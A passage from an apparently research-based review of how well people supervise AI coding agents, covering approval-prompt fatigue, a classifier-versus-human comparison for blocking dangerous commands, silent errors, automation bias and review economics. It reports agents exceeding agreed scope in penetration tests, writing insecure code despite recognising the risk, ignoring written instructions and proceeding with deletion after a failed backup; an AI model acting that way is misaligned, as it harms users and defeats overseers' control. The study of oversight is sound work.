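Security is a good place to look for a link between expertise and safety, because an insecure program usually works normally until somebody attacks it. In the best-known early experiment, by Perry and colleagues (2023), 47 students and professionals did security-related programming tasks. Those who used an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* that Perry's participants with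 security experience were less likely to trust the assistant and copy its output.

Other small experiments with assistants of that generation gave milder results. Sandoval and colleagues found that students with AI introduced at most 10% more security bugs than those without it. Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, made code more secure on a harder problem and had no effect on an easier one.

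Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 159 developers, most of them freelancers. Each built part of a website, including registration and login, using either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Each program scored one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided, such as storing passwords unsafely. The 138 programs that worked averaged 1.8 points without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with the paid version, but these differences could be due to chance.

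More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code. Jost and colleagues give two different estimates of the effect, but in both, about five more years of experience went with less than half a point extra. Developers with security experience did no better than those without. They averaged 1.95 points, compared with 2.20 for the others, though this difference too could be chance, and a single training course counted as security experience.

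The analysis also pooled people who worked with AI and people who worked without it, so it can't show whether experience helps people catch the assistant's mistakes or just makes them better programmers in general.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 professional developers on two Java programming tasks: setting up a secure connection to a server, and letting a program read a user's Gmail account with permission. Each developer had Copilot for one task and no AI for the other. Copilot roughly doubled the share of working programs on the Gmail task, from 45% to 91%. But no program on either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot and whatever the developer's background. For instance, no developer made the program check that the server's security certificate belonged to the server it was trying to reach,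 so an attacker could have posed as that server.

Because everyone failed this test, it cannot show whether more expertise helps. It does show that ordinary professional experience was not enough, even though the researchers had told the developers that they would assess security. Only one of the 22 developers who used Copilot for the secure connection, and three of the 22 who worked without it, said that the result was insecure. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which is now very old, and a current agent might well have avoided some of these mistakes.

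Only two developers deliberately brought up security with Copilot, and both rated their own security knowledge highly. One asked Copilot to double-check its code, and it fixed a serious flaw. The other asked for a security review and received several sensible recommendations, but ended the task without fixing the existing flaws.

Evidence from real agent sessions is more recent, but it does not compare users by skill. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. A model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. The researchers also ran a security scanner on the code before and after each commit. It found 0.12 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when people wrote all the code, 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing, and 0.47 when agents wrote practically all of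 it.

The three groups may have been building different kinds of software, and a scanner's warning does not prove that code is vulnerable. But users in all three groups objected to the agent's output about equally often, after roughly 46% of prompts. Frequent correction, which would count towards expertise in Anthropic's ratings, was not associated with safer code here. People object to problems they can see, and security flaws are rarely visible on the screen.

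*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the publicly deployed applications it examined. These were made by vibe coding, in which people describe what they want and judge the result mostly by running it. The 91% figure doesn't measure how many of the vulnerabilities a skilled user would have prevented. However, agents often recognised a security risk and produced the insecure code anyway, so a user who knew enough to ask about the risk might have prevented some.

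In interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional software engineers, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) found that they used to think about security while writing code but now tend to leave it until they review the code. Their expertise then protects the software only if the review takes place.

Users with more expertise often may not get better or safer results. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) reports a survey of 162 vibe coders, divided equally between non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups held similar views of the quality of AI-generated code. The only respondents who admitted never checking it before use were non-developers, but only about 45% of the professionals said they always checked it.

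## Can human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Human reviewers approve many dangerous actions when an agent asks permission for every step. They do better when they check a single piece of work for errors, especially if they know the subject. But even experienced people accept a lot of wrong advice that looks right.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired by a research vendor for a coding study in an artificial test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the agent's real request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

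143 of the testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a program that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even early on, before they had much time to get tired, testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

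Ordinary users also accept 97% of approval prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone is weak evidence that they miss mistakes, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer might accept 97% too. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Some of these rejections probably don't catch mistakes, because the user has just changed their mind or wants something simpler. Still, a plan is easier to judge because it describes the job in ordinary language and comes up once, while an approval prompt may show only a line of shell commands and be one of dozens that afternoon.

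Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference.

### What a second check adds

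In the experiment, a person and a classifier together caught little more than the classifier alone. People blocked six commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that people approved.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they caught 937 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier caught alone.

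If the two checks had been independent, people would have blocked the same 13.6% of the classifier's 116 misses as they did of everything else, which is about 16 commands. The combined detection rate would then have been:

1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.890) = 0.905, or 90.5%

But people caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

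Human review added little mainly because the reviewers caught so few dangerous commands. Even if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have added only 1.5 percentage points, and the shared misses cut that gain by more than half. Shared misses could matter much more with a better reviewer. An engineer who catches half of all dangerous commands would raise the combined detection rate to 94.5% if their misses were unrelated to the classifier's, but would leave it at the classifier's 89% if they caught only commands it would have blocked anyway.

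Even a weak reviewer can help substantially by catching commands that the classifier misses. A reviewer who caught only 105 of the 1,053 commands would raise the combined share caught to 99% if the classifier had missed all 105.

Two checks that rely on the same information are likely to miss the same mistakes. For example, a command to delete a folder called "old_tests" looks harmless to a classifier and to a reviewer who doesn't know the project, but not to the engineer who knows that the folder holds the only copy of last year's results. Reviewers who see the results of another check first can also miss what it missed. In an experiment with 29 professional developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that those who started from an automated review concentrated on the parts of the code it had highlighted. A second reviewer will probably add more by looking at the work before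 reading the first review.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had nothing at stake because the project wasn't theirs and no customer depended on it, so they may not have cared what happened to the files. Anthropic doesn't break the results down by expertise, so a group of specialists could have done much better than the overall figure. It also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

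Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

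The experiment tested commands, but many important errors in technical work never appear in a command. For example, an agent can assume the wrong supports at the ends of a beam without asking permission. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review an agent's actions during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers are using. That advice is consistent with the experiment, because someone checking one important change to a familiar system is in a very different position from a tester on the fiftieth prompt.

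People did much better in an independent experiment by Yan, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Those who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions, letting through 96 of 238 (40.3%). The session was short and more than a third of the actions were bad, which probably kept people alert. Bad actions are much rarer in real work, so the true figure for a long session may well be closer to Anthropic's.

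Yan also asked one group to write rules for the agent before the day began. In the initial sample, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action, so letting users write their own rules is not an easy solution.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to think people would pay more attention if the work were real. Much of the strongest evidence of automation bias came from online workers doing tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found a much weaker bias or none.

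In real sessions studied by Anthropic, people approved some very damaging actions on their own systems. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

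*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than others did for six of the seven types of action.

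Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to say they often approved some actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also see more approval prompts, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar command without close review can be reasonable. The results still suggest that high stakes alone will not make people read the prompts.

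### Silent errors in finished code

There is some evidence that knowledge helps people review finished work, which is a different job from approving actions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and an agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and in the other two passed the checks but contained a silent error that the researchers had planted. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

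The programmers readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). Those who rated themselves advanced in Python fixed 57%, intermediates 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

This is the closest we have to a direct comparison between domain expertise and tool experience, and it favors domain expertise. But the percentages are rough, because only seven people called themselves advanced and only six beginners.

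In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did more than run the required checks, so laziness does not explain most of the failures. But many of the extra checks could not have revealed the error. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

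In 40 cases the programmer tested something relevant to the task, and in 35 of those the test exposed the error. In five of those 35, the programmer looked at the evidence but did not realise what it meant. Programmers fixed 26 of the 30 errors they recognised this way, and found and fixed two more by other means. Subject knowledge could help at each of these steps.

The programmers' confidence was a very poor indicator of whether they had missed an error. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at four or five out of five. They fixed 28% of the silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three tasks. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but several said that learning of a failure had made them check more carefully.

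Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar problem with even smaller pieces of code. An assertion is a line that checks whether a program's result meets some condition. In one example, a program reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. One model's assertion for this program should only have avoided comparing a number with itself, but it ignored all pairs of equal numbers, so it could give the wrong answer for a list containing 5 twice.

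The study's 86 Python programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain English did not help overall. Programmers were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, but more confident with poor explanations than with none. The assertions came from old models, but the programmers had difficulty reading logic, and newer models don't change that.

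Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Such a reviewer may follow the review procedure and still not understand the code well enough to object to it.

### Does experience protect professionals from bad advice?

Much of the controlled evidence on how professionals handle wrong LLM advice comes from medicine. In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given unaltered advice.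 The gap was 14 points after adjustment.

All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course in using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Using AI in the trial was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it did not fully protect the physicians from errors in the AI's advice.

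Good advice from an assistant can, on average, correct more mistakes than it causes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered questions alone and then again after seeing an assistant's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

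The cited passages strongly influenced which wrong answers physicians accepted. In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the assistant offered a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that matters. An engineer could presumably make the same mistake with a clause from a real building code that doesn't apply to the structure.

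These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random. But 20 of the 46 physicians had at least ten years' experience after residency.

The best evidence for a clear comparison by experience is a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which used simulated AI advice rather than an LLM. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the study's results.

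| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the advice was wrong but little when it was right. A manager who looked only at average performance might conclude that juniors with AI were as good as seniors, and not discover the difference until the AI failed. Even the most experienced radiologists, however, got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. It adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, which is a concern for long calculations and large programs.

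Reviewers can do better when they are shown which advice is likely to be unreliable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was in general, and a traffic light that showed how reliable its advice on each case was likely to be. That group scored 7.6 points higher, though the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

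Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a computer system by attacking it with the owner's permission, and they must stay within an agreed scope. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 participants by experience and gave an agent to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Over eight hours, the participants with an agent found more genuine weaknesses on more machines, but they also ran far more tests on machines outside the agreed scope.

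On a real job, going outside the scope could mean attacking a hospital's or a supplier's computers without permission. The participants had the scope in writing, so they did not have to find a subtle error to prevent this. The pairing balanced experience between the two groups, so the main comparison cannot show whether more experienced testers controlled their agents better.

### Engineering students who knew what to look for

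Comparable trials of practising engineers seem to be lacking. The nearest evidence is a study of 38 engineering students at one university (Deutsch and Oca, 2026, *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*). Each student judged four GPT-5.1 solutions, two right and two wrong, to multiple-choice questions on basic mechanics and electromagnetism.

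The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time (70 of 76 judgements), but they also rejected 21% of the right ones. They were therefore better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, although Deutsch and Oca, who report these figures, state the opposite at one point.

They also report that students who used AI more often were less accurate, but this correlation may have little to do with missing errors. The score counted all four judgements, including those of correct solutions. Of the 22 mistakes the students made, 16 were rejections of correct solutions and only six were acceptances of wrong ones.

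Deutsch and Oca contrast their students with an earlier study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh, Kou and Zhang, 2024), which examined ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. More than half of the answers were incorrect, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. The share of incorrect answers comes from an old version of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how often current models are wrong. The rate at which participants missed errors is probably more durable because it describes human readers, though it also depends on how obvious the errors were.

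The students' 92% and the testers' 13.6% are not directly comparable, but the contrast is useful because few supervisors of agents work in conditions as good as the students'. The students were asked directly whether each of four short solutions was correct, in a subject they had studied. The testers answered a stream of requests while trying to do something else.

### Approving every action or reviewing a few things well

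All this is a strong reason not to ask people to approve every action. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The user will see a dangerous request about once every ten working days, after approving roughly 999 safe ones. A company that relies on such prompts gets little protection from them, even though it can show that a person approved each action.

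In focused review, someone who knows the subject examines a few important decisions, with enough time and a real expectation of finding errors. None of these studies tested that combination on real engineering work, so whether it works remains an open question. Some results are promising, such as the advanced programmers' higher success rate and the large share of plans that users reject. But even the advanced programmers missed 43% of the silent errors in very short programs. Work that could injure someone would need another check in addition to an expert's review, preferably one that doesn't miss the same errors.

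## How do experienced users supervise agents, and where should expert attention go?

Experienced users put most of their effort into preparing the task and checking the result, and less into watching the agent work. They have to choose what to check because agents now produce more work than anyone has time to read closely.

The most detailed account of their habits comes from 17 interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, held in July and August 2025 and published in June 2026. Like the researchers, twelve of the developers worked for Microsoft, largely because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. The other five described similar experiences. But most of the 17 worked at wealthy companies where the cost of running an agent hardly mattered. On production software, they usually gave agents jobs that took about a minute or less, so their habits may not suit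 someone who leaves an agent running for hours.

### Before the agent starts

The developers set limits in advance through settings and written instructions. One kept a file of basic instructions in the project for the agent to read and considered it the most important asset he maintained. Others listed things the agent must never delete. These limits prevent failures that the developer has already seen or can imagine, even when nobody is watching the agent.

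Precautions do nothing about a failure nobody has thought of. Agents also may not follow written instructions. One developer said the agent sometimes followed them and sometimes went off on a tangent. A setting that blocks access to the customer database is much safer than an instruction to stay out of it. Not everyone could choose the settings, though. One developer used an agent that another team had installed, and several felt they had little control over how their agents worked. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% said they restricted what agents could access.

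Next, the developer and the agent draft a plan together, which the developer questions, for instance by asking why the program needs two classes (building blocks of code) when one might do. Many developers split the job into small pieces they can test separately. One developer, whose agent kept misunderstanding what he wanted, wrote the few central lines himself and let the agent do the rest.

Planning lets users catch misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. It also keeps decisions consistent. One developer who had left an agent to work alone found that it made an important technical decision in one part of the project, forgot it, and made a different one a few hours later.

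The survey suggests that misunderstandings are the main problem. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

But developers often don't know how much detail an agent needs, and at some point explaining the job takes longer than doing it. A plan also leaves out whatever the developer overlooked. The engineers in the Buildrix study all omitted something from their original requests, and an agent that agrees to an incomplete plan will carry it out as written.

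### While it works and afterwards

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents live. Most didn't look at the agent's reasoning unless something prompted them to, and those who did usually skimmed it. Watching can catch an agent that is stuck in a loop or has drifted from the task, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong assumption, which may take up one line of a long log and cause no delay.

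The researchers suspect that people skipped this step because their tasks were so short. That is plausible, since there is little point in watching a job that finishes in 40 seconds. A year later, 57% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Longer tasks may have made watching more worthwhile, or people may overstate how much they watch.

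When describing how they supervised agents, the interviewees talked most about reviewing the work afterwards. They compared the new code with the old, ran tests, tried the program themselves, or asked another model to judge it. This catches unfinished code, unhandled special cases, and calls to parts of the program that don't exist, but it happens too late to stop the agent from deleting or sending something it shouldn't.

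Reviewing an agent's code was also harder than reading one's own. One developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size because she had not written the code. An agent may alter something else when it fixes a mistake, so a careful reviewer has to reread everything after each round of corrections. In the survey, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

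### Four shortcuts in reviewing

The interviewees took shortcuts to cope with all this reading. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four, and regard them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can read everything, but each shortcut fails in a different way.

Several developers checked the plan carefully and then treated it as a record of what the agent had done. One looked only at the plan and the final result and did not care what happened in between. Suppose the plan is to back up a table of customers and then delete the duplicates. The backup fails because the disk is full, but the agent goes ahead with the deletion. The plan still looks sensible and the table looks tidy, but the company no longer has a copy of anything the agent deleted by mistake. Only a record of the commands would reveal this. Wu and colleagues found that just 20% of developers logged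 or audited what their agents did.

**Treating passed tests as proof.** One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. This could work where the tests cover everything that matters, but then all the expertise has to go into the tests. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can put the same misunderstanding into each. Tests also tend to check what the program should do and leave out what it must never do.

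The developers skimmed file lists, function names, or the agent's summary of its changes. Skimming is a good way to notice a missing file or a function with no purpose, but a poor way to notice a wrong formula. One developer checked whether the agent's work matched the reasons it gave, but a wrong assumption would easily pass that check because the agent would use it in both. Another asked for a diagram of how data moved through a large change, which at least let him check the structure without reading every line.

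**Trusting agents with unfamiliar technology.** A developer who did not know a code library said she usually had to trust the model about it. The researchers see signs of automation bias here, but also trust by necessity, since people who lack the knowledge can't easily check the model's answers. Another developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked legitimate. A third ran the same request through two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

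The last shortcut is probably the most dangerous, because people check the least in the areas they know least about. It is also the easiest to fix if the company has someone who knows the area well. The developer new to Go could ask a colleague who knows it to spend half an hour on the riskiest part.

### More freedom and more interruptions

Usage data show how supervision changes as people gain experience with a tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had already had. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.

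| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. A beginner approves each action in advance, so has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches it, and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users are still supervising and have dropped only the advance approvals, which do little good.

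Another interpretation is that experienced users grow complacent, because an agent that has worked well 700 times seems trustworthy and approving each step becomes a nuisance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without interrupting. This is weak evidence of complacency, since most turns may need no interruption. The increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns doesn't prove vigilance either, because users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while those who approve automatically can stop it only by interrupting. To know whether people intervene more overall, we would need to count refusals as well.

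Many interruptions are also unrelated to errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% figure holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some support to the complacency reading. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action tested, developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions without close review more often. They did not seem to compensate with more safeguards, since none of the 110 comparisons between freedom and safeguards showed a significant link. These are self-reports, and respondents may have monitored agents in ways the survey did not cover.

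Each reading is probably true of some people. Anthropic's experienced users are also an unusual group. Their accounts were all created after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before then. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions, and that its default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action. Because Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August, the share of people who use it is now an even weaker measure of how much they trust the agent.

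Fewer interventions are not always a bad sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Usage data can't show whether people step in when they should, which is what matters. A better test would be to plant errors in the long sessions of beginners and veterans and count how many each group stopped.

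Anthropic warns against applying its findings beyond software. In software, people can usually run the code and see whether it works, but in other fields, checking may take as much expertise as doing the job. A structural engineer, for example, can't test a design by constructing the building. A user learns from 750 sessions to recognize a stuck agent, but not to tell whether a bending moment is correct.

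### What to review first

People who can't check everything need a way to rank the work. In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) propose a grid with four levels of autonomy and three levels of impact, in which risk rises with both. At the lowest level of autonomy the model only improves what the user gives it, and at the highest it acts with nobody checking. Low impact means errors have minimal or reversible consequences, and high impact means they could seriously affect safety, reliability or legal compliance.

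One of their examples is a tool that tells people with little legal knowledge whether a law applies to them. They rate it high-risk because an error could be expensive and the users can't tell whether the answer is right. Their remedy includes having a legal expert check the answers before anyone acts on them.

Their other example is a tool that suggests improvements to engineering requirements. They rate it low-risk because the user must approve each change and will therefore notice problems immediately. That seems too optimistic, given the experiment in which 1,053 testers mostly approved a dangerous command. If the user clicks "accept" every time, the tool is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official level, so a team should rate a tool's autonomy by what people actually check.

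Thomas and Wagner (2026) add a third consideration in *Culture Clashes*, a paper written for a congress of the engineering society SAE. It covers safety-critical systems, those whose failure could hurt people. Their IAO taxonomy classifies uses of LLMs by impact, autonomy and the observability of what the model produces. For a reviewer, observability means how visible an error would be. They also warn against relying on the tools too much and against rejecting them without good reason.

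Jobs that look alike can need different amounts of expert attention because mistakes are easier to see in some than in others. An agent that restyles a web page can leave a button in the wrong place, but the first person to open the page will see it. A mistake in how the same page rounds prices can overcharge customers for a year unnoticed. The expert's time is better spent on the rounding change, even if the restyling involves ten times as much code.

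Otten and colleagues include reversibility in their definition of low impact, but it makes sense to add it to these three as a separate question. The table applies all four questions to some invented jobs.

| Job | Autonomy | Impact | Would an error show? | Can it be undone? | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyle an internal web page | High | Low | Yes, at once | Yes | A quick look |
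| Rewrite the rule for calculating refunds | High | Medium | Not for months | Partly, with many apologies | Expert review before release |
| Calculate the size of a floor beam | Low | High | No | Not cheaply once built | Expert review before use |
| Delete old customer records | High | High | Only when someone needs one | Only from a backup | Expert approval and a tested backup |

The beam case fits poorly into Otten and colleagues' categories. They reserve the highest one for uses that combine high autonomy with critical effects, and the assistant had low autonomy because it only answered a question. Yet the error would be serious, hard to see and expensive to correct, and low autonomy protects people only if the person in charge can judge the answer.

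In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that outside customers had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a company required human approval for only those actions, a person would get about one request for every 125 actions and might actually read it. But the estimate comes from a model that was given one action at a time, and whether an action is reversible often depends on facts outside the record, such as whether last night's backup worked. Someone also has to notice an error before it can be undone. A company that could restore its old refund rule in a minute won't do so while everyone believes the new one is correct.

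Developers seem to want this kind of protection. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, and 59% of the answers mentioned firmer limits, a clearer view of the agent's actions, or a way to undo them. At present, autonomy depends more on the developer than on the task. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, differences between activities such as testing, planning and security explained only 2%, and neither explained the rest. Companies that leave the choice to individuals will therefore have cautious developers spending time checking trivial work while important work goes unchecked by more relaxed colleagues.

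### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule can put rough numbers on these judgements. A review pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the work contains a serious error, d is the reviewer's detection rate, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of the review.

In an example with invented figures, an agent has written a program that calculates prices. There is a 5% chance that the program contains a serious error, which would cost the company $20,000. A review costs $150.

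- An expert who catches 80% of serious errors saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $800 on average.
- A reviewer who catches 10% saves 0.05 × 0.1 × $20,000 = $100, less than the review costs.

The company gains $650 on average from the expert's review and loses $50 on the other, although the signed form would look the same after either one. A reviewer has to catch at least 15% of serious errors to justify the $150 cost of a review. In a small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and self-described beginners fixed 17%. At those rates, an advanced programmer's review would save $570 and a beginner's would save $170, barely more than it cost.

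An expert may charge more than a beginner, but in this example the expert would be worth hiring at any price up to $800. A weak reviewer could also be worth using if the price were low enough, as a quick automatic check often is.

The chance of error, p, should include only errors that nothing else will catch. If the tests already find most mistakes, p falls and a review is worth less. The remaining errors are probably harder to see, so d may fall too. The same applies as agents improve. If the other figures stay the same, the expert's review is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a serious error drops below about 0.9%.

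Being able to reverse a mistake reduces L, the loss it causes. Suppose the company can restore the old prices from a backup and refund everyone for $1,000, and is sure to notice the problem within a day. The expert's review would then save only $40 on average, so the company should skip the review and rely on the backup. If nobody would notice for a year, the backup would barely reduce the loss.

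An assessment of expert review should count false alarms, because somebody has to redo the good work that a reviewer rejects. The engineering students who were very good at rejecting wrong solutions also rejected a fifth of the right ones.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares averages, which is a bad way to judge losses that a company could not survive. Suppose a job has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that would cost $1 million, and an expert's review still catches 80% of errors and costs $150. The review saves $80 on average, so under the rule it isn't worth doing, even if a $1 million loss would bankrupt the company.

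Suppose a small firm does 1,000 such jobs a year. Without reviews, it has about a 10% chance of at least one million-dollar loss each year. Reviewing every job costs $150,000 and cuts the chance to about 2%. If one such loss would close the firm, the owners may well think the reviews are worth the cost. The rule is even less suitable when the loss is someone's life. For high-risk uses, Otten and colleagues call for extensive validation, a fallback if the model fails, and a structured case for safety, without making these depend on whether each check pays for itself.

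The chance of a rare error is also hard to estimate. Nobody can tell from a few dozen jobs whether it is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and at 1 in 1,000 the same review would save $800.

The saving from a single review also leaves out the value of learning. A company that reviews only the jobs where it expects trouble won't find out how often the others go wrong. It could have an expert check a few supposedly safe jobs at random to estimate p better, and occasionally plant a known error to measure d. Reviews also teach people, though in a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), 62% of developers said that reviewing now felt less like an opportunity to mentor the author, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt he was just passing comments back to a model.

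### Not enough hours to review everything

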